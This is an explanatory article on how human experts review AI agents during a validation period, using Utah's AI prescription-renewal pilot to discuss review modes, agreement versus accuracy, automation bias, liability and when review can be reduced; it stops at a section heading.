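# Human review of AI agents during validation: who decides, for how long, and when review can be reduced

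## How an arrangement works in which the agent recommends and an expert decides

An AI agent is a software system that carries out a task over several steps and can act on its conclusions, for example by sending a prescription to a pharmacy or changing a program's code. When an organisation first gives an agent work in which mistakes have serious consequences, it often has the agent recommend and a human expert decide. The validation period is this first stretch of real use, when people check the agent's work to learn whether they can rely on it. Organisations usually plan to reduce the expert's part as the agent's record grows. People disagree about when that is justified, and some think it never is.

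### One prescription renewal

A patient in Utah who has used lisinopril, a common blood-pressure drug, for several years and has run out of refills would ordinarily need a clinician to authorise more. Since the winter of 2025–26, such patients have also been able to seek renewals through an AI agent run by Doctronic, a health technology company. The agent handles renewals of about 190 drugs under a temporary waiver of state rules. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which the parties signed in October 2025 despite its title, describes the steps.

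The patient opens an account, proves their identity through an outside verification service and uploads a photograph of the pill bottle or its label. The agent matches the name on the label to the patient and reads the drug and dose. If it cannot, the process ends and the patient gets an email address for technical support. Otherwise, the agent queries Surescripts, a company whose database holds patients' medication histories. If it finds a more recent prescription at a different dose, the case goes to a physician.

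The agent then asks about eight topics: the exact drug and how the patient takes it, the condition it treats, whether it is working, side effects, other medicines and supplements, recent illness and laboratory tests, allergies, and current symptoms. It compares the answers with clinical guidelines and either recommends a renewal of 30, 60 or 90 days or escalates the case, which means passing it to a physician. Clinical complexity, conflicting information or signs of a complication should trigger escalation, and the patient can ask for a physician at any point. According to the state's data sheet, as quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Doc in a Box* (2026), the agent escalated 28% of cases in the pilot's first five months, and the company then arranged telehealth appointments for those patients.

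When the agent recommends renewing a prescription in the pilot's first phase, a physician licensed in Utah reads the information the agent has gathered. The physician either approves the prescription, which then goes to the pharmacy, or withholds approval and asks for more information. If the physician and the agent disagree, reviewers look at the case again and score its medical risk (Utah Department of Commerce, *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation*, 2026).

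The company logs every decision point. Each month it sends the state the number of requests the agent accepted and denied, and how often physicians agreed with the agent. The renewal also goes into the Surescripts database, but the patient's own doctor gets no alert. Managed Healthcare Executive (2026) reported that the company leaves it to patients to tell their doctors.

The physician can miss the agent's error when both rely on the same answers from the patient. Lisinopril, for example, can raise potassium in the blood, sometimes dangerously. Suppose a patient's last test showed high potassium, but the patient, when asked about tests, says everything was fine. The agent recommends renewal, and the physician, reading the same answers, approves it. Both are wrong, but the log records only that they agreed. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) discusses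 a version of this problem when it considers whether the pilot should require access to the patient's existing health record.

### Who can stop a wrong renewal, and when

In *shadow running*, the people making the decision don't see the agent's output. A physician handles the lisinopril request as usual, the agent works through the same request in parallel, and someone compares the results afterwards. The agent's mistakes cannot reach the patient, who faces only the usual risk of physician error. Doctronic's proposal to Utah cited something similar, a comparison of its agent with board-certified clinicians on 500 urgent-care telehealth visits. The treatment plans matched in 99.2% of cases and the leading diagnosis in 81%. This counts as shadow running only if the clinicians worked without seeing the agent's conclusions, and urgent care is a different task from renewing a long-standing prescription.

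Under *approval before action*, nothing the agent recommends takes effect until a person accepts it, so a physician can stop a wrong renewal before it reaches the pharmacy. The Utah agreement requires this for the first 250 patients, and physicians were still approving every renewal seven months into the pilot, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. The patient has to wait for the physician, and reviewing each case takes up some of the physician's time that the agent is meant to save.

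In *review after the fact*, the agent sends the prescription and a physician checks every case later. Utah plans this for the next 1,000 patients. Until the physician reviews the case, only the patient and the pharmacist are in a position to intervene. The pharmacist can see that the renewal came from an AI system and may refer it to a physician. Once the physician reviews the case, a phone call can still prevent further harm. If the patient has taken the tablet every morning for years, a day's delay in review may do little harm. If an action cannot be undone, such as deleting the only copy of a file, a later review can only protect future cases. According to Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026), August AI, a second refill company that Utah authorised in October 2026, will also start with approval and move to retroactive review.

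With *sampled review*, the agent acts and a person later checks a share of the cases. In Utah's third phase, that share is 5 to 10% each month. Even at 10%, physicians will on average never see nine in ten of the wrong renewals, and they may see the tenth weeks late. This gives the patient with high potassium almost no protection. But the sample can reveal a pattern, for example that the agent too readily accepts what patients say about their blood tests, and the company can then correct the fault for later patients.

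In *autonomous operation*, no person routinely looks at cases, before or after the agent acts. Someone learns of a wrong renewal when the patient falls ill, a pharmacist objects or an automated check flags it. The later renewals in the Utah pilot don't meet this definition, because the agreement keeps the monthly sample and physicians still take the escalated cases. *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah*, in Becker's Hospital Review, nevertheless described those renewals as autonomous.

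### The reviewer's three jobs

A physician who approves renewals during a validation period is there to catch bad ones before they harm patients. Each decision also provides evidence about the agent, because it counts toward the monthly figures that the state will partly rely on when deciding whether to reduce review. The physician's decision also determines who is responsible if the patient is harmed.

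These jobs have separate histories. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) traces the phrase "human in the loop" to three fields: aviation, where the person prevents unintended harm; autonomous weapons, where the person authorises a consequential act; and machine learning, where people's responses help to train the system. This history fits a validation period only loosely, because validation measures a system rather than training it, but it helps explain why people came to expect so much from a "human in the loop".

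Utah's biggest change is to who bears responsibility. Normally the doctor who signs a prescription answers for problems the patient has with it. In Marketplace's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* (2026), the Stanford health-law professor Michelle Mello said it is unclear whether the company behind the AI will bear the same responsibility, because courts have hardly faced the question. Under the agreement, the state will not take licensing action against a clinician who is only the named prescriber on a renewal and has no direct dealings with the patient. Patients keep their right to sue. Doctronic holds malpractice insurance that covers the AI, but its terms of service disclaim liability for the system, as *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) points out. Patients therefore can no longer be very sure from the name on a prescription who will answer for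 it.

A design that suits one of these jobs can be poor for another. The clearest example is the order in which information appears on the physician's screen. If "renew" comes first, with a summary under it, the physician can confirm a routine case quickly, and more patients get their tablets on time. But people are more likely to agree with a system's decision when they see it before forming their own, a tendency that Mitchell and her co-authors discuss as anchoring bias. The physician's approval may then partly reflect the agent's recommendation, so even a thousand approvals are weaker evidence than they seem. For better evidence, the physician would read the patient's answers and decide before seeing the recommendation, but that takes about as long as doing the renewal without the agent.

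Preventing harm and measuring how often the agent errs require different kinds of review. To prevent harm, scarce physicians are best assigned to the renewals that look risky, but measuring the error rate requires a random sample that includes routine cases. One named person must be responsible for the decision and have the power to refuse, although the evidence is better when two or three people judge each case separately. When the physician blocks a renewal, no one learns whether it would have caused harm.

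### Agreement is not accuracy

The easiest number to collect is the *agreement rate*, the share of the agent's recommendations that a reviewer accepts, because it requires only the log. Checking whether the recommendations were right requires a *reference standard*, the best available measure of the right answer, obtained independently of the agent. For lisinopril, that might be the decision of a panel of physicians who have the patient's full chart and the actual potassium result but haven't seen the agent's recommendation. Calculating the *detection rate*, the share of the agent's actual errors that the reviewer notices, also requires such a standard.

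Here are 100 invented cases in which the agent recommended renewal, a physician reviewed the recommendation, and a panel of this kind later established the right answer.

| | Physician accepts | Physician rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Renewal was right | 90 | 3 | 93 |
| Renewal was wrong | 5 | 2 | 7 |
| Total | 95 | 5 | 100 |

The physician and the agent agreed in 95% of cases. The agent was right in 93 of the 100 cases, and the physician caught two of its seven errors, a detection rate of 29%. In the five cases the physician missed, the patient received a drug they should not have had, and the log lists these cases as successes.

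A 95% agreement rate could also describe a much better situation, in which the agent errs five times and the physician catches every error and rejects nothing else. A little algebra shows why the figure cannot separate the two. Write *e* for the agent's error rate, *d* for the detection rate and *f* for the share of sound recommendations that the physician wrongly rejects. Then

agreement rate = (1 − *e*)(1 − *f*) + *e*(1 − *d*)

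and the share of all cases in which a wrong recommendation gets through is *e*(1 − *d*). That is one observed number and three unknowns. Worse, agreement goes up as detection goes down. A physician who approved all 100 cases unread would report perfect agreement.

In the published Utah results, the agent recommended renewal in 72% of cases. Fierce Healthcare reports that the first physician agreed with 91% of those recommendations. When the first physician asked for more information, a second reviewed the case, and in 97% of cases at least one of the two found the renewal appropriate. A second review is reasonable because physicians differ, but letting either physician confirm the agent's recommendation can only raise the figure. The reviewers were also Doctronic's own physicians and relied on information the agent had gathered, so a renewal based on a patient's misremembered potassium test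 would count towards the 97%. The state has since begun an independent review, which would come closer to a reference standard if its reviewers can look beyond the agent's notes.

When an agent and an expert disagree, the agent is not necessarily wrong. In Doctronic's urgent-care comparison, experts reviewed the cases where the agent and clinician had reached different diagnoses and rated the agent's performance better in 36.1% of them. Counting every disagreement as an agent error would have undercounted its successes.

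### Origins, and the present disagreement

*Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978), a study of remotely controlled underwater vehicles, describes ten levels of automation, from a person doing everything at level one to a machine performing the whole task unaided at level ten. In the condensed version that later writers usually print, the computer at level five carries out its suggestion if the person approves, which is roughly approval before action. At level seven, it acts and then informs the person, which is roughly review after the fact. The scale is useful for specifying who decides, but it has no level for sampled review because it ranks ways of handling a single decision rather than many. It also doesn't measure how carefully the person reviews.

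In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983), a psychologist at University College London, found the position of operators in automated industrial plants close to absurd. Engineers install the automatic system because it does the job better than the operator, then ask the operator to check that it is doing the job properly. Skills fade without use, so an operator who must take over in a crisis is out of practice just when the work is hardest. Even a highly motivated person cannot keep watching a display for more than about half an hour when very little happens on it. Making operators write down the readings does not help much, because people can copy numbers without noticing what they are. The National Research Council's *Supervisory Control Systems* (1983) described such jobs as combining "very high levels of responsibility and very little to do".

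Not all of this applies to the physician in Utah. The half-hour limit is for watching a display on which little happens, whereas a queue of renewals requires a new decision every few minutes. A physician clicking "approve" is more like the operator copying readings. Bainbridge's remark that automation can make the difficult parts of a task harder by removing the easy parts also applies. Once the agent handles the routine renewals, physicians see mainly the escalated ones and have less everyday practice to draw on.

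There are three views on how long such an arrangement should last. The first is that an expert should decide every case. The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) holds this view for prescriptions, on the grounds that even a routine refill requires fresh clinical judgement. The second, which Utah's pilot follows, is that review should start with every case and be reduced in stages as the agent passes *gates*, conditions that must hold before each reduction. The third is that automated checks and firm limits on what the agent can do should replace case-by-case approval, because people who approve one request after another stop examining them.

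## The case for keeping the decision with an expert

On 20 April 2026, eleven of the fourteen members of the Utah Medical Licensing Board, which advises the state on regulating doctors, asked the state to suspend Doctronic's AI prescription-refill pilot immediately. "Each refill requires reassessment and clinical decision-making," they wrote. The dose may need changing, a side effect or a new medicine may have made the drug unsafe, or the drug may have stopped working. Patients who keep refilling without an assessment can spend months or years on a treatment that a doctor would have changed. KUER's *Utah dismisses medical board call to halt its pioneering AI prescription program* (2026) reports that the board's chair, Alan Smith, had expressed a fear at a March meeting that nothing would happen "until we have some deaths". The members said they supported the legislature's wish to explore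 AI, but they objected to giving it this task and to learning of the pilot only after it had begun.

The state refused the next day. The Utah Department of Commerce replied that the pilot was already operating safely at the standard of care because a physician was still reviewing every renewal. That was a reasonable answer for April 2026, but the state plans to withdraw that review if the agent performs well, so the reply did not answer the board's main claim that every refill needs a clinician.

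The American Medical Association (AMA), the largest association of US doctors, has taken a similar position, though less consistently. Its chief executive, John Whyte, told Fortune in January that medicine is about "judgment, context, and accountability" as well as reaching an answer, and that even a small error rate can do real harm when a system handles many patients (Nolan, *As Utah gives AI the power to prescribe some drugs, physicians warn*, 2026). In June the association's delegates adopted the principle that AI should assist and not decide on its own (American Medical Association, *AMA policies to ensure AI supports—not replaces—physician judgment*). They also told the association to press for laws requiring autonomous clinical tools to work "at the direction of the treating physician" (Henry, *With AI increasingly part of care, transparency and quality are musts*). Doctronic's agent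 would probably fail that condition even while physicians approve every renewal, because the reviewers work for the company and the patient's own doctor gets no alert.

Later AMA documents are more open to change. In an August statement, the AMA and the Digital Medicine Society said they did not aim to preserve "every task physicians perform today", as quoted in TechTarget's *AMA, DiMe launch AI framework for physicians amid rapid tech progress*. In October the association published a framework for AI agents under which clinical authority "should be earned through evidence" and oversight can change as the evidence does, Kallur reported in *American Medical Association Releases AI Governance Framework*. This is close to the view that review can be reduced in stages. Earlier that month, Whyte had doubted that AI tools practising on their own could meet the high standards they should be held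 to, HealthDay (2026) reported. The association seems to hold that no such tool has earned independence yet. In its letter, the board says more clearly that refills should stay with a clinician permanently.

Both bodies combine three independent arguments: experts notice things the agent was never told, patients are owed a human decision, and a person must answer for the result.

### Noticing what the agent was not told

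Lisinopril gives some patients a dry cough. A patient who blames the cough on a cold will answer "no" when the agent asks about side effects, but a doctor in the room would hear it. Daniel Aaron, a physician and legal scholar at the University of Utah, told Straight Arrow News in *Paging Dr. Algorithm* that patients who come in for a renewal mention a headache or a rash, and the clinician assesses it. Doctors also use expiring prescriptions to get patients in for other checks, and these visits can turn up problems unrelated to the drug. In *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals*, Stanford health-law professor Michelle Mello counts the loss of that contact among the pilot's risks.

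The board's argument strongly supports seeing a doctor, but it gives much less support to having a doctor approve the agent's recommendation. The reviewer in Utah reads the answers the patient typed and, like the agent, cannot hear the cough. The reviewer would need the patient's chart, a conversation with the patient, or both to provide the benefit the board describes.

In ordinary practice, doctors also compare less favorably with the agent than the board's letter suggests. Doctronic observed in its proposal, which the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy attached to its agreement with the company, that clinicians often renew prescriptions without clinical interaction with the patient. An agent that asks about eight topics may learn things that a hurried doctor would not, although the doctor may have the potassium result on the screen. Which of them misses more has to be measured,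 and the answer will differ between drugs. The case for a doctor is stronger for drugs whose doses need frequent adjustment and for patients whose condition can change quickly. Sara Gerke, Ravi Parikh and Glenn Cohen singled out both in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, according to the University of Illinois College of Law's *Is Utah's first-in-the-nation pilot program allowing AI to renew prescriptions legal*.

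Better agents would weaken this argument. A viewpoint in the medical journal JAMA predicts that in cognitive medical work, AI alone will probably outperform both physicians and physicians working with AI. Its authors include the investor Vinod Khosla and the head of a health AI company. The editorial *Artificial Intelligence Should Not Prescribe Alone*, by contrast, argues that present evidence may support supervised use in selected settings but does not justify autonomous prescribing. If the forecast proves right, anyone who still wants an expert to decide every case will have to rely on the other two arguments.

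### A human decision as something owed

Some people would keep the decision with a human even if the machine made fewer mistakes. They think anyone whose health, income or liberty is at stake should be able to make their case to someone who can understand it and be persuaded by it. Whyte has similarly said that patients deserve decisions guided by a physician who understands their individual needs.

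The case for keeping the decision with an expert is strongest when a request is denied. A patient whose insurer refuses to pay for an operation wants reasons and a chance to reply. The American Medical Association opposes letting AI substitute for physician review in coverage decisions. A patient whose lisinopril renewal is approved has less reason to object, unless the renewal was a mistake.

For that reason, the argument supports a right to reach a person more strongly than a rule that a person must decide every case. Patients in Utah's pilots already have this right and can ask for a human at any point without giving a reason, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*. Patients who know this and still choose the agent have arguably had what they are owed. A defender of the rule can reply that the choice is not very free when seeing a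 doctor means waiting weeks. All but five of Utah's counties lack enough primary care physicians in at least part of their territory, according to Doctronic's proposal.

### Someone who answers for the result

When a prescription renewal injures a patient, someone should explain what happened and pay compensation, and if the cause was carelessness, someone should also face discipline. A company can pay compensation, but it can't be disciplined by losing a medical licence, because it doesn't have one. In KSL's *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?*, Eric Bressman of the University of Pennsylvania said that Utah had in effect given a medical licence to something that is not human. He and other experts in the article wanted AI prescribing to meet standards as rigorous as those for doctors, but did not oppose it.

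Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy organisation, wrote to the state in support of the board. It asked that every renewal remain attributable to a licensed clinician "who meaningfully reviews patient-specific circumstances". Without the requirement for meaningful review, the state could comply by printing a doctor's name on each prescription. A person can fairly be held responsible for a decision only if they had the time and information to make it, and the power to refuse.

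### What the law requires of a reviewer who nearly always accepts

European law makes parts of these arguments legal duties. It does not apply to a Utah company treating patients in Utah, but it contains the most developed account of when a person's involvement counts.

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers to design "high-risk" systems, including many used for hiring or judging creditworthiness, so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. They must also be able to stay alert to automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's advice even when it is wrong. Article 26 requires organisations using such a system to give oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

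These duties were to apply from 2 August 2026, but amendments that year postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the sensitive uses listed in the Act, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products already regulated by EU safety law. Even then, Article 14 will not generally require a person to approve each output. The main exception is remote biometric identification, such as matching a face in a crowd against a database, where two people must usually confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it.

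A reviewer's 99% acceptance rate would therefore not in itself breach Article 14, but it would be a reason to look further. If the reviewer had twenty seconds a case, or a manager who complained about every refusal, the organisation would struggle to show that it had given the reviewer real authority.

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, instead gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Under guidelines that European data protection authorities finalised in 2018, an organisation cannot avoid this rule by having an employee click "accept". Oversight must be more than a token gesture, and the person doing it must have the authority and competence to change the decision.

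The EU's Court of Justice went further in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit-rating agency. A bank had refused someone a loan after receiving SCHUFA's score. SCHUFA argued that the bank, not SCHUFA, had made the decision. But the German court that referred the case had found that a low score almost always led banks to refuse consumer loans. The Court of Justice held that producing the score is itself an automated decision when a lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, the bank would be unable to explain the score to applicants, and the agency, which could explain it, would not have to under the rules on automated decisions.

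Under the ruling, a company that sells an AI agent does not have a complete defence just because a person at the customer makes the decision. Suppose a clinic's physicians accept 97% of the recommendations from an outside company's agent. If they examined each patient's record and reached the same answer independently, they did not draw strongly on the agent. If they cannot show what they examined, they look much more like the German banks. An accurate agent is not exempt, because the ruling depends on how heavily people rely on the score, not on how often the score is right.

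However, Article 22 makes exceptions for automated decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or made with the person's explicit consent. With a contract or consent, the person keeps the right to human intervention and to contest the result. The conditions are stricter for health data, but explicit consent can still be enough. A European patient could therefore agree to a fully automatic renewal, which is very different from the Utah board's position.

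The United Kingdom rewrote its version of Article 22 in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. A decision now counts as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. The Act sets no acceptance rate above which involvement stops being meaningful. It directs organisations to consider, among other things, how far they reached the decision through profiling, the automated evaluation of a person's characteristics. A physician who nearly always agrees with the AI agent can pass this test if they read each case, but should fail if they approve without reading.

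Under the UK test, a decision counts as automated unless a person is involved in taking it. A physician who first sees a renewal the day after the agent sent it was not involved, however thorough the later check. Replacing approval before the agent acts with review afterwards would therefore turn a human decision into an automated one. UK law now allows most significant automated decisions if people can learn of them, respond, obtain human intervention and contest the outcome, but it keeps tighter limits on those that use health data.

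US federal law requires that a "practitioner licensed by law" do the prescribing. Gerke and her co-authors ask whether a drug prescribed by an AI system is therefore "misbranded", which can carry civil or criminal penalties. Utah can waive only its own rules, so the federal requirement still applies. If a court read that requirement to mean a human prescriber's own judgement, a physician who merely lent their name to the AI's prescriptions might not be enough.

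### Who is liable in the Utah pilots

The state's agreement with Doctronic puts most of the legal risk on the company. Doctronic is "fully responsible" for monitoring and operating the service, and must protect the state agencies from claims arising from its work. Patients can still sue, because the state has given up only its own power to enforce certain licensing rules.

In its published answers, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy describes the licensing standards for the professionals named in each agreement as "untouched". But the Doctronic agreement shields clinicians who are only the named prescriber from the state's rules on unprofessional conduct, which seems to contradict that description. The clause may also discourage physicians from reviewing renewals. On a plain reading, a physician who reads the file and approves the renewal is more than the named prescriber,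 and so may not be protected.

The state also says companies must carry malpractice insurance covering the AI or insure themselves, and that their contracts forbid them from broadly disclaiming liability for medical harm. The main clauses Doctronic signed in October 2025 contain neither requirement, though the state has since amended the agreement. Doctronic says its malpractice insurance for the AI holds the system to the same legal standards as a doctor, but courts and legislatures decide which standard applies.

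Mello told Marketplace that the courts have yet to settle what that standard is. If Doctronic's terms of service still disclaim liability for the system, they seem to conflict with the rule the state describes. Stanford Health Policy's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program* reports that Mello thinks the pilot deserves analysis and not "dismissal out of hand". She objects that patients are taking part before anyone has settled who has what obligations to them.

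Removing the approving physician could change whom a patient can successfully sue. Under the "learned intermediary" doctrine in US law, a drug manufacturer generally meets its duty to warn by warning the prescriber, who is expected to use that knowledge in treating the patient. Etkin and Joralemon argue in *Who bears liability when AI gives bad prescribing advice* (2026) that the doctrine operates differently when AI advises a clinician and when it advises the patient directly. A physician who approves a renewal fits the role of intermediary, but if the agent acts first and a physician checks later, it is less clear who received the warning on the patient's behalf.

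Without accessible records, an injured patient may be unable to tell whether the agent misread an answer or the physician overlooked a warning. Public Citizen wants those records to show what information the system used, what it recommended and how the clinician responded. The agreement exempts Doctronic's agent from a telehealth rule requiring providers to keep medical records and make them available to the patient, although the company has promised to log every decision point.

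Newer pilots still use a physician's name even where the physician's role has become small. Nolla Health's agent began prescribing acne creams in Utah in October 2026, and its prescriptions carry a clinician's name although no person writes them, according to HealthDay. After Nolla met the licensing board, the state agreed that a physician chosen by the board would oversee the reviews, but no doctor makes the prescribing decision.

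### False reassurance and misplaced blame

Many people in Utah object that lasting human review limits access to care. Patients who cannot get an appointment may run out of tablets, and a missed renewal can also do harm. Reason's *Utah's AI Prescription Experiment Faces Resistance From the Medical Establishment* (2026) presents the doctors as obstructing affordable care. Public Citizen replied that staff shortages cannot justify weaker safeguards. Neither that reply nor the board's letter compares the harm from missed renewals with the harm from wrong ones.

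In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), technology policy scholar Ben Green surveyed 41 policies that call for people to oversee government algorithms and compared them with research on how people use algorithmic advice. He concluded that people mostly cannot provide the oversight these policies require. Worse, he argued, the promise of oversight makes it easier to adopt a flawed system, because an agency can answer critics by pointing to the human in charge without addressing whether it should use the system at all.

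The exchange in Utah fits this pattern closely. The board asked for suspension, and the state refused, saying that a physician was reviewing every renewal. The state did not show how many of the agent's errors those physicians were catching.

Green proposes that an agency should have to show that an algorithm suits the decision, and produce evidence that the planned oversight works, before using it. The public could then examine the agency's case before it went ahead.

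In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Elish argued that the person overseeing a complex automated system can end up taking the blame, which protects the system and its makers. The title refers to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. One of her cases is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. After ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected and the pilots suddenly had to fly by hand in conditions where they had little practice. They made serious mistakes, but Elish argued that the focus on those mistakes drew attention away from the automation that had shaped them.

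A later criminal case more closely resembles a validation period. In 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona, while Rafaela Vasquez, the operator Uber employed to supervise the car, was looking at a phone. The US National Transportation Safety Board named Vasquez's inattention as the probable cause, but also faulted Uber for assessing risk poorly and doing too little to address complacency among its operators. Prosecutors found no basis for criminal charges against Uber. Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. Vasquez was at fault, but so was Uber, because it gave one person a monotonous task and relied on unbroken attention.

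Some clinicians already expect to be liable if they follow a wrong AI recommendation. A psychiatrist in *Healthcare Professionals' Perceptions of AI-Assisted Clinical Decision-Making in Jordan* expected this "because I am the clinician of record" and could find no answer in Jordanian law on whether the hospital or the software company would share the blame.

### How defenders reply

Defenders can accept much of what Green says. If reviewers approve cases without examining them, the organisation can give them more time and better information, and require them to record their reasons. Public Citizen asked for oversight that is "substantive, not symbolic", and wanted medical boards to require documents showing when clinicians intervene or reject the AI's output. Such records would reveal a physician who never rejects the output. They cannot by themselves prove that a physician who sometimes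 does is rejecting it in the right cases, so Green's demand for evidence is harder to meet than Public Citizen's.

The licensing board has a more direct reply, because it asked the state to stop the pilot until experts had discussed it, not to add more approvals. That request is compatible with Green's argument, and probably closer to his remedy than the state's decision to continue with a physician reviewing each case.

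The usual answer to Elish is to match responsibility to control. Kallur summarises the AMA's October framework as saying that accountability should follow each participant's authority, control, knowledge of the risks and ability to prevent harm. In November the association's delegates voted to seek laws that would protect doctors who decline to follow an AI recommendation, and that would make the vendor, manufacturer or distributor liable when a defective clinical AI product harms a patient, according to NewsBreak's *AMA Seeks Legal Protection for Doctors Who Reject AI Advice*. These rules would make it safer for a reviewer to refuse a recommendation, which matters if review depends on such refusals to protect people.

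The more blame passes to the vendor, the less a physician's signature adds, which weakens the argument from accountability. But medicine already divides responsibility between clinicians and manufacturers. A surgeon answers for a badly performed operation, and a manufacturer for a faulty implant. A physician could likewise answer for approving a prescription renewal without reading it, and the company for software that misreports what the patient typed. Responsibility is harder to divide when the faults combine. If the agent's summary leaves out a patient's high potassium result and the physician approves without asking for it, both the company and the physician had a chance to prevent the harm. A court would have to decide how much a careful reviewer was entitled to trust the summary.

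## The case for withdrawing review in stages

Supporters of staged review agree with the Utah licensing board that an untested agent should not prescribe alone, but disagree about what should happen once the agent has a record. Having an expert read every case takes up scarce time and makes people wait. Each reviewed case also adds to the evidence about how reliable the agent is, so the reason for reading every case should weaken as good results accumulate. An organisation that sets the conditions for reducing review (the gates) before it sees the results is less likely to end review too soon out of impatience or continue it indefinitely out of habit.

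### What it costs to review everything

Becker's Hospital Review reported that Doctronic charges patients $4 for a renewal and $39 for a video visit with one of its physicians. Four dollars pays for very little of a physician's time, so the company would struggle to keep that price if a physician had to read every file indefinitely.

In the pilot's early results, the agent recommended renewal for 72 out of 100 requests and escalated the other 28. Under the sampling planned for the last phase, physicians would still handle the 28 escalated requests but would check only four to seven of the others. They would see roughly a third as many requests as under full review. Most of these would be escalations, so the company has a strong reason to make the agent escalate less.

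The state puts more weight on delays in care. In its May 2026 memorandum, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy argued that new patients can wait weeks or months for an appointment, while the agent could handle an eligible request in minutes. It cited an estimate that 22% of adults in the state have no primary care provider. The shortage may get worse. Dan Liljenquist of Intermountain Health, a large hospital system, expects up to 40% of today's providers to retire by 2035, according to KPCW's *Utah's new agreements could bring AI to more healthcare processes*.

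Like Doctronic in its proposal, the office questioned how careful ordinary renewals are. Utah pharmacists can give a patient an emergency refill of a non-controlled drug, for 30 days or the quantity last dispensed, without the prescriber's authorisation. This counts against the claim that every refill requires a fresh clinical judgement, since state rules already allow some without one. But the office conceded that a pharmacist may know the patient, and that records matter most in the long-term treatment that Doctronic handles.

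Nobody yet knows how much the pilot benefits patients. The memorandum cites an estimate that about 125,000 Americans die each year because people do not take their medicines as prescribed. Doctronic's co-founder Matt Pavelle told Fierce Healthcare that about 30% of the problem comes from difficulty in getting a prescription, including being unable to afford the drug. Expired refills account for a smaller share. About three months into the pilot, the state said in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* that it had no robust evidence of benefits, because it had scheduled most of those measurements for later phases. It would therefore have to decide whether to reduce review before it had measured how much patients benefit.

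### Learning from a record

Hospitals already withdraw supervision from new doctors in stages. Residents spend years treating patients under senior colleagues, who step back as they see good work. State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the medical board, lists a monitored "digital residency" among the long-term models the state was considering for AI. Federal evaluation of the system's training would come before the residency, and continuing enforcement by the licensing division would follow it.

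An agent's record is in some ways easier to use than a resident's. The same software handles every patient, and the company logs each decision, so reviewers can go back over hundreds of similar cases. But a resident has also completed medical school and passed examinations, and a supervisor can ask why they chose a drug. The comparison therefore supports learning from an agent's record more than it supports requiring any particular number of cases.

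Fixing the gates in advance matters because both sides have reasons to misread the results. A company that earns more when physicians do less may dismiss a handful of errors as early problems that will pass. A regulator that will be blamed for an injury may keep asking for another month of data. Margaret Busse, who runs the Utah Department of Commerce, said in the department's *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* that the state's approach gives companies "the certainty necessary" to develop their products. Clear gates would provide some of that certainty, because a company would know what it had to achieve.

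The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy says in its published answers that pilots leave full supervision "on evidence, not on schedule", and that a company that misses a benchmark does not advance. It says a tool ordinarily has to reach a numerical agreement rate before leaving full supervision. The Doctronic agreement, which came before the others, contains no such number.

### Doctronic's three phases

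The company's proposal forms Schedule B of the agreement, and part 3C sets out the phases. This is the plan as the parties signed it in October 2025:

| Phase | Patients | Physician review | Measures the company reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | First 250 | Every renewal, before it goes to the pharmacy | Share of requests the agent approves; agreement with physicians; share of prescriptions successfully transmitted |
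| Two | Next 1,000 | Every renewal, after the agent has sent it | The same, plus how often patients and pharmacists ask for a physician |
| Three | All later patients | 5 to 10% of renewals each month | All of the above, plus patient satisfaction and time from request to pharmacy |

In phases one and two, the physicians judge whether each renewal decision was clinically appropriate. They also check whether the agent took an accurate medication history, screened properly for drug interactions, and assessed and reasoned about symptoms well. In phase three, the company adds a quarterly analysis of escalated cases and an annual review of clinical outcomes. A language model checks every conversation throughout the pilot, including those the physicians don't see when they review only a sample.

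Press accounts of the first two phases have differed from the signed agreement. In January 2026, Becker's Hospital Review reported that physicians would review the first 250 prescriptions in each class of medicine, but the agreement counts the first 250 patients overall. The state has since changed the rule, and each group of medicines now advances separately after 250 prescriptions in that group, which is close to what Becker's reported.

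Under the agreement, physicians check every case in phase two, and sampling begins only in phase three. The state's April letter to the medical board also describes phase two as a review of each prescription soon after the agent issues it. Fierce Healthcare, however, reported that the company would check 10% of cases in phase two.

The change to separate groups makes the first phase much longer. If the groups match the classes in the agreement's drug list, there are at least nine, and physicians would have to approve at least 2,250 prescriptions before the whole list could leave phase one. Common blood-pressure drugs would probably leave it long before blood thinners. This order is sensible because a wrong renewal of a blood thinner can cause serious bleeding.

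But drugs in one class can carry very different risks. The original list put lisinopril in the same cardiovascular class as flecainide, which treats abnormal heart rhythms but can also cause dangerous ones. Under the new rule, 250 mostly routine lisinopril renewals could have moved both drugs into phase two. The state has removed flecainide from the list, along with butalbital, a sedative used in headache medicines. The same problem could arise with other drugs that patients rarely request.

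### What it takes to advance, and who can stop the pilot

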